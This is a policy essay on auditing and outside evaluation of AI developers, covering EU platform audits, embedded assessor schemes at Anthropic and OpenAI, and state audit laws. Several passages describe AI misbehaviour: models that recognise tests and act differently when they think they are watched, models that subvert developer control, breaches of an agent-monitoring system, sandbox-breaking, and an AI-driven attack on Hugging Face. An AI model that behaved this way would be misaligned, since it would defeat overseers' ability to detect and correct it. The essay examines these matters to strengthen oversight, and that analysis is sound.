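X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the industry group's advice. In 2024 it was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk, although the Commission was already investigating X on the same subject. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. It also criticised X's policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI thought it could also create risks.

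X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might reach different conclusions. It then hired BDO, which belongs to the industry group. In the 2025 audit, BDO gave no conclusion on the obligations under investigation.

There can be good reasons to change auditors. Some EU audit rules require it, and the Florida study suggests that a new inspector often reports more. But X chose both when to change and who came next, and it could predict from the industry group's guidance that BDO would withhold its opinion. Albert asks whether this is a form of capture. BDO may simply have been following its profession's usual practice. In that case the incident would be less sinister, but other platforms could copy it more easily.

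### Decay at one platform

The European audits of systemic risk were mostly weak from the start. In the first round, auditors were already checking procedures and leaving out opinions. They gave no opinion on systemic risk for four of 19 services in 2024. In 2025 they reached no conclusion on the main duty to assess it for about 18% of services, or roughly four, which does not show a decline in the audits. The one clear example of decay is X, where one auditor reported specific failures and the next gave no opinion on the same duties while the investigation was still open.

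The narrower obligations have given less reason for concern so far. Auditors continue to find faults, and platforms seem to be correcting many of them. Two complete rounds of audits are too few to show whether that will last, and a platform can also refuse to act on a finding. In 2026, Pornhub again declined to introduce age checks across its site, saying they would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI, which audits Pornhub, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row.

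## Outside evaluation of frontier AI developers

The European audits will cover ChatGPT as an online service, but not how OpenAI trains its models or uses them internally. Outsiders mostly examine that work at a developer's invitation. The deepest access goes to embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both opened embedded assessor schemes in autumn 2026, on rather different terms.

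### Before the embedded schemes

Through 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK government institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had tested its o3 model. These testers saw early versions as well as release candidates.

OpenAI required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything, according to contract excerpts in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Results from unreleased models and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, though some declined, and said that no payment depended on the results. Several evaluators published reports under these terms.

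Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before the public can. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

Outside evaluators gained more access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

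In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that Altman's pledge followed public alarm over an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that ten days after the pledge, OpenAI had not named a partner or set terms.

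### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun working inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the New York Fed's examiners deferred to the banks.

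Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. In its first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included around fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

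METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help rival developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it listed important evidence that it could not discuss.

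Anthropic's reason is fair, because details of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that worries METR. But readers have to take much of the report on trust. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's readings, whereas another evaluator who wanted to recheck METR's reasoning would first need Anthropic's permission to see the same evidence.

Private access had already proved useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of an Anthropic report from August. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement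 was not false, but readers without private access could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture, which it pays. Both have less access and weaker publication rights than METR. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator.

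### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four groups and gave each its own assignment.

Apollo Research set out to answer the broadest question. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether the company's models try to subvert their developers' control. They planned to look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own day-to-day use of the models, and to ask whether anyone could detect it.

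METR's first assignment is to look for misbehaviour, with freedom to set its own priorities, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A further test of OpenAI's monitoring has been agreed only in outline. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that this looks like contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, because Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, which makes Goodfire closer to an adviser than an overseer.

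Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff individually, provides computing power and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment. It can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

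Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the assessment includes at least one such model. If it found a serious problem in one of these models, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish the finding.

The rules on talking to staff are also restrictive. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This second rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken and a stray remark is poor evidence. But private conversations are one of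 the few ways to learn what a company has chosen not to write down, and an employee may be less frank if the company has to be told.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad risk assessment, starting with the speed of AI research | A separate assignment for each assessor |
| Length | Anthropic promised ongoing access; the first assessment took eleven weeks | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
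| Redaction | Anthropic can remove any non-public information | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |
| Delay | METR published its first report a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for publication to wait |
| Funding | METR takes no payment but uses Anthropic's models free | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing |
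| Ending the arrangement | Anthropic could withdraw a voluntary commitment | Pilots expire, and any extension needs OpenAI's agreement |

Anthropic's terms are better for an evaluator in most respects, especially their open-ended length and broad scope. But Anthropic's right to redact is at least as wide as OpenAI's, and Anthropic has already used it heavily. The first reports from OpenAI's pilots will show how OpenAI uses its redaction right.

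### Government evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test frontier models, but they have relied largely on developers to provide them voluntarily. The British government put £100 million into its institute's predecessor in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American body in 2024. Those figures are too old to show what either can do now, but the gap suggests that the American body was limited from the start by funding as well as access.

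Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that CAISI was about to get a new director. A new director won't necessarily weaken an agency, but evaluators who depend on goodwill may have to rebuild some of it each time the leadership changes.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

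A developer that has watched this happen to a rival will probably agree to a request for voluntary access. In that sense, the US government has more power over developers than METR or Apollo does. But that power depends on officials wanting to use it, and a later administration could drop the framework without asking Congress to repeal anything.

Outsiders would also find it hard to notice the framework decaying. In November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There is good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to figures such as how many models the government tested and how many days it had for each. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate coverage,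 and the framework could decay in its first year without any public sign.

### How many evaluators there are

Only two of the embedded teams, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, have announced their size, and each has six people. With the other assessors at both companies, the total might be between 20 and 40, but that is a guess, and some of them will stay for only a few weeks.

If METR kept up its effort at Anthropic all year, it would supply the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people. Apollo's six people working for four months would add two more, so the two teams would provide about 4.5 full-time people over a year.

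GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment of at least three areas, with detailed reports at least every quarter. The areas are how a developer monitors its AI agents, how it restricts what they can do, and how well its models are aligned. If each report took as much work as METR's first one, about 28 person-weeks, two developers would need 24 reports a year (2 developers × 3 areas × 4 quarters), or 672 person-weeks. That is about 15 full-time people at 44 working weeks a year. Five developers would need about 38 people.

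The other teams at Anthropic and OpenAI make up some of the difference between 4.5 and 15. Later reports may also take less work than the first, especially if evaluators hand more of the analysis to AI. But the estimate doesn't include back-checks or extra reviews after incidents.

Companies of this size can easily afford 15 or even 38 people. Finding people with the right skills is harder, because the developers want to hire them too. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such a purchase could remove a whole group of potential outside evaluators.

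Individuals' moves between evaluators and developers also matter. OpenAI evidently expects some, since its rules for its pilots include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. As in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, the hope of a job with a developer could make an evaluator lenient. An evaluator who never takes such a job may still have friends at the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them, as *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out.

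Models also change faster than evaluators can report on them. GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* dates the system card for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 9 July, less than three months later. A four-month assessment could easily produce a report on a model that OpenAI has already replaced. That report would still be useful if any problem it found came from how OpenAI trains models in general, which is a reason to examine the training process as well as individual models.

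### How tests lose their value

An evaluation can detect less each year even if the evaluators keep their staff, money and access. One reason is that the tasks become too easy. Suppose the chance that a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* is

1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))).

On a test of 100 equally hard tasks, a model whose ability matches the difficulty scores about 50. A model one unit more able scores about 73, which is an obvious improvement. But the same one-unit improvement, from four units above the difficulty to five, raises the score only from about 98 to 99. That difference could easily be chance, so the test can no longer measure the improvement.

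Tests that have become too easy are a particular problem when they are meant to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. A low score is reassuring, but a near-perfect score on easy tasks doesn't show whether the model could do the dangerous task itself. Evaluators then have to write harder tasks, and as models improve, fewer people have the expertise to write them. An overseer who keeps running the old test on schedule will learn almost nothing from it, even if every model is tested.

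Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found this model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than the company's other recent models did.

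Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never in a task it identifies as a likely test. If it identified none of 1,000 tests, it would misbehave in about 50 of them. If it identified 20% of them, it would misbehave in about 40, and if it identified 96%, in only about two. An evaluator who compared the first result with the last would conclude that the model had become 25 times safer, even though its behaviour in real use had not changed.

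A real model can consider the possibility of a test and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't mean that 96% of the results are worthless. But Apollo and OpenAI have shown in joint research that models' awareness of being evaluated does affect their behaviour. The problem resembles the FDA's announced inspections of foreign factories, except that a model can recognise a test without being told about it.

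Embedded assessors can partly avoid this problem by examining records of what models did during ordinary work inside the company. A model is less likely to treat such work as a test, although one that readily treats situations as tests might still do so. Apollo's plan to examine how OpenAI uses its own models internally was therefore one of the most valuable parts of Apollo's pilot, but the plan is now in doubt.

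### Access that companies can withdraw

On 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo cannot answer most of the questions it set out to.

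It is too early to call this sidelining. Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, and the two organizations may have understood a vague agreement differently. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Still, the dispute shows how much depends on who interprets the scope. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked the necessary access.

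Even so, evaluators have gained a good deal since November 2025. They can now study training as it happens and, in some cases, interview staff. The most important change may be their right to discuss their own working conditions. The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 made the agreement confidential, so an evaluator with Meinke's complaint might have had to keep quiet. Apollo can now explain publicly what it couldn't assess, and Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI declined. Results from unreleased models are still off limits in Transluce's pilot.

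Gyges argues that none of this makes METR a real check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. METR has since shown that it will correct the impression a company gives the public, but his point about authority still stands. METR once wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". An embedded assessor has access and staff, but it lacks two other parts of an oversight regime: a mandate that the company cannot cancel and consequences if the company ignores its findings.

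A company that threw out its evaluators would attract bad publicity, so access is more likely to shrink through narrower assignments and pilots that nobody renews. Evaluators gained access when the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public and Anthropic and OpenAI were matching each other's promises. Weingast's theory would predict that access will narrow as public attention fades. Transluce's follow-up is an early test. OpenAI has agreed in principle to give Transluce "broader and deeper" access for a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details.

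## The new laws on frontier AI audits

From 2028, Illinois will legally require developers to have an audit, which they cannot cancel. Embedded assessors have no such legal backing. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. New York considered making audits compulsory but dropped the requirement.

### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden, this made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers.

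The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train an equally capable model and stay exempt. The computing threshold may also become outdated. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, some of those models will fall below the threshold even though no one decided to exempt them.

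Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that this gave the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise. Just under 13 months remain.

A developer must hire an auditor every year, but the act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The only deadline is for the developer to publish the report within 30 days of receiving it. An audit that began in 2028 could therefore still be unfinished when the next one was due to start. A court might treat a long delay as a failure to have an audit, but the act does not define how long is too long. English council audits fell far behind even with firm deadlines.

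### What the auditor checks

The auditor has to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI, and avoid misleading statements about any of this. The framework explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them.

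Suppose a framework promises that, before every release, outsiders will test whether the model can help with biological weapons, but the developer skipped this test for one model out of five. The auditor would describe the lapse, give the developer's reasons and recommend improvements. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor might have nothing to report. Schwab's *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes this criticism of New York's law, which also penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks and so gives them a reason to promise little. Schwab would have auditors judge whether the framework itself is good enough, which Illinois does not require.

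The Illinois report does have to go beyond a checklist in one respect, by assessing the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. An audit like this at Boeing might have found the pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

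Auditors are entitled to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the models, so auditors may have to negotiate for those. Developers can also make auditors read documents on site and forbid them to take notes or keep copies.

Such restrictions make sense, because an auditor's laptop would be an obvious target for anyone trying to steal a developer's secrets. But an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. A back-check would also be harder, since the second team could not see what evidence the first had relied on.

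### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment cannot depend on the audit's results, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent to do the audit and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a consulting contract may not. Schwab cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while also consulting for it. An auditor that earned ten times as much from advising a developer as from auditing it would have a strong reason to be lenient, even if its audit fee were fixed.

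Auditors may also go easy on a developer because they hope to be rehired. A developer cannot pay extra for a clean report, but it can choose a different auditor the next year, as X did under Europe's platform rules. In Gujarat, false reports fell by about 80% after researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Illinois leaves all three largely to the developer. Its act also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop an auditor's employees from taking jobs with the developer.

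No public body checks the auditors' work. Illinois has no licence or register for them, and the act gives officials no specific power to inspect auditors' files or bar bad auditors. Only the developer can be fined. If a developer hired an obviously unqualified auditor, the attorney general could argue that the developer had not obtained the audit the law requires, but a careless audit by a qualified firm would be much harder to challenge.

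### The report that the state receives

Developers must publish the audit report and send it to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, but they can first redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version.

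In 2024 the California Legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. It would have required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and given the attorney general the unredacted report on request. Both SB 1047 and the Illinois bill required the developer to keep a full copy of the report for as long as the model was available plus five years, but the Illinois bill gives officials no express right to see that copy.

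Oddly, the Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps voluntarily from a developer or through a court order. The exemption also weakens one argument for redaction, that giving the state a full report would make it public. Hackers could still steal the report from a state computer, though officials could reduce that risk by reading it at the developer's office.

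How much this matters depends on what developers remove. If they redact as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's first report, officials will have little basis for judging whether the auditor was too lenient.

Officials will have some other sources of information. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and send summaries of their assessments of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. The act also protects employees who manage these risks if they tell the attorney general about a violation. All of these sources except the employees depend on what the developer chooses to write.

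### Fines and funding

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. A developer that has no audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own framework. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and trivial for the largest developers.

Bad publicity may deter them more, because a missing audit should be easy to notice. From 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the emergency management agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the audit reports on developers' websites. New York City has no such list of employers that use hiring software. A developer could stay off the Illinois list by not filing, but that costs $1,000 a day, and it would be hard for such a large company to do this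 unnoticed.

Funding also looks more secure than in many older regimes. The agency must charge large developers for the cost of administering the act, including any shortfall from earlier years, so its budget depends less on whether legislators remain interested. Unlike the industry fees at the FDA, these charges are not tied to approving the companies' products.

However, the agency has almost no role in the audits beyond receiving the reports. From 2029, it must publish a yearly report on AI safety, but that report does not have to include the number of audits developers completed or what the auditors found. Even a well-funded agency could leave the audit reports unread, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did for years.

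### California's voluntary audits

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish the criteria and application requirements by 1 January 2028. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organization. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets no date for the first designation.

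Designated organizations can take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. Each must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and any changes in its governance. It does not have to report what it found at any company.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the bill's framework as voluntary, and the law explicitly does not require anyone to have an audit.

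Under an earlier version of the bill, if a certified AI system injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that legislators dropped this presumption. In the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The change protects victims from a lenient certifier, but leaves developers with much less reason to pay for an audit. Demand will probably depend on whether customers, insurers or other states start to ask for audits.

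AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The same agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. An audit is covered if it checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Developers are still free not to hire an auditor.

The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has several safeguards that Illinois lacks:

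- Auditors cannot evaluate their own earlier work for the company.
- People who worked for the company on the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.
- Auditors must report what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access.
- They must keep the evidence for their conclusions for at least ten years.
- The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

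Accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from some of these requirements, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

To register, auditors describe their services, standards and qualifications, and the agency publishes what they send without testing their skill. The law requires audit teams to be competent, but the agency may not find out that a team was incompetent until somebody complains. Few outsiders will know enough to complain, because the report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it or show it to the state.

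Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs at companies they audit. An earlier version would have barred them from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit, so they could start talks as soon as it ends. An auditor who hopes for such a job still has much the same reason to be lenient.

The register could be expensive for a small profession. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 100 registered auditors had to cover all of that, each auditor would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small non-profit evaluator might not. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and the legislature has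 to approve any spending from them.

It is unclear whether auditors doing Illinois work will have to register in California. "State law" in a California statute presumably means California law, so auditing compliance with the Illinois act alone would not require registration. But California already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and an auditor might check the same framework for both states. California's rules would then require that auditor to keep evidence for ten years, while Illinois's would let the developer forbid the auditor from keeping copies. Auditors would need to resolve this conflict in their contracts before starting work.

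### Does New York require an audit?

New York's RAISE Act does not require an audit, although some descriptions suggest it does. The law firm Kilpatrick reported in *From Transparency to Oversight* that the act requires a yearly independent audit, but it was describing an early version of the bill and warned that amendments already agreed with the governor might remove the requirement.

The drafts help explain the confusion. The bill as introduced in the New York State Senate let developers redact a safety protocol or an "audit report". In a later Senate version, the same definition covers only the safety protocol, which suggests legislators had removed the audit before the governor signed the bill in December 2025.

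The amendments then replaced the whole article. Governor Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no audit clause. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

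MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also concludes that the final act omits the audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois duty in New York or California.

New York's attorney general can, however, seek the same fines as in Illinois if a developer's framework promises outside evaluation and the developer doesn't carry it out. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act using fees from developers. The office can make rules that add reporting and publication requirements, but using that power to make developers hire auditors would be a stretch.

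### The four state laws compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The company that wants an audit | Nobody has to; the developer decides whether to use evaluators |
| Who pays? | The developer, whatever the result | The developer can pay market rates, whatever the result | Normally the company; reasonable fees are allowed | The act has no rule |
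| Who checks the auditor? | No public body | The state agency, which can suspend or remove a designated organization | The state agency, after a complaint; the accountancy board for accountants | No public body |
| Who sees the full report? | The auditor and the developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy | The act has no rule on audit reports | The auditor and the company | There is no required report |
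| What happens if there is no audit? | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the developer's own framework promised one |

Illinois requires audits of frontier AI developers. California does not, but its law contains most of the checks on auditors. Illinois audits begin a year before California's register of auditors opens, and a developer subject to the Illinois requirement can use an auditor that California has never designated or registered.

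### The argument over national standards

Industry opponents object that without national standards, auditors would have to make subjective calls. A developer could face bad publicity or a fine because it happened to hire a stricter auditor than its rivals did.

The objection has some force. An auditor can easily check whether a developer published its framework or ran a promised test, but will find it harder to judge whether a lapse was "material" or whether a safety team had enough authority. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but those mostly cover how to collect evidence and avoid conflicts of interest. They don't specify how much testing is enough for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

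California could have filled part of this gap. A version of SB 813 that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in 2026 would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher one for safety. The final law dropped the commission and focuses on who is qualified to be an auditor. It does require working groups, including safety experts and engineers from rival AI companies, to help identify standards.

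Schwab answers that a legal duty should come before detailed standards, because regulators can write the criteria afterwards. A compliance audit also needs less of a national standard than the objection implies, since the auditor mostly checks the developer against its own framework. Developers that want auditors to make fewer subjective judgments can write more precise commitments.

In Europe's audits of online platforms, most auditors avoided judging systemic risks. This suggests that vague standards are more likely to make auditors too soft than too harsh. An auditor who wants to be rehired has good reason to resolve doubts in the client's favour. Better standards would therefore help the public at least as much as the developers, but waiting for those standards would mean having no compulsory audits in the meantime.

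### Proposals and European rules

Other proposals would change who the auditors are or where they work. A draft federal bill would use licensed private verifiers, Virginia has opted for a study, and a California bill of December 2026 would place auditors inside developers. The California bill addresses the main weakness of voluntary embedded schemes, which is that companies can withdraw access. But the experience of the New York Fed's examiners suggests that a legal right to be in the building would not be enough by itself.

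The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it lets developers do this themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers who sign the act's voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

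The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators. But if developers hire away the best ones, more models will qualify for it, and outside evaluation will shrink without anyone breaking the code. Exempt days for the nurses in Rajasthan increased in much the same way.

The EU has also postponed the act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. The postponement did not remove the evaluation duties for general-purpose models, but it shows that a start date set in law can change. Illinois's audits are still more than a year away.

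### Could federal law end the Illinois audits?

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers, so one federal statute or court ruling could end the requirement across the United States. In December 2025 a White House executive order told federal agencies to work towards a national AI policy and told the Justice Department to examine whether state AI laws conflict with federal aims or burden interstate trade. Kilpatrick notes that the order does not itself suspend any state law. Suspending one would take a court ruling or further federal action.

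The Illinois act may be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than New York's. New York limited its act to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. MultiState thinks this limit may help the act in court. Illinois applied a similar limit to its disclosure statements but not to its audit clause.

The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal rule that officials have designated as equivalent, but the rule must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The voluntary federal testing framework of June 2026 would not qualify because it does not require such audits. Congress could still override the state law without requiring any audits in its place.

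That would be open repeal, and voters would know whom to blame. Long doubt about whether the audit duty will survive could weaken the audits less visibly. Firms may hesitate to train auditors for a duty that might disappear before 2028, and the attorney general may avoid suing over a poor audit if the developer would respond by challenging the whole act. The duty could then remain in force for years with too few qualified auditors and no fines.

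## Warning signs that an audit regime is failing

If the Illinois audits weakened in that way, developers would still publish a report every year. Outsiders would have to spot the problem from figures such as how many audits end in an opinion and how long developers take to fix what auditors find. Any one of these figures can improve while the audits get worse.

### Three years in an invented regime

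Suppose a regulator oversees 20 AI developers, and each must undergo five audits a year on subjects such as security and safety testing. In the first year, auditors deliver only 60 of the 100 reports on time, so the regulator starts fining developers for late reports. Auditors who run out of time then sign a disclaimed opinion, which gives no conclusion, as many council auditors in England did. By the third year, 95 reports arrive on time.

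| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits due | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reports on time | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| On time with a full opinion | 55 | 48 | 40 |
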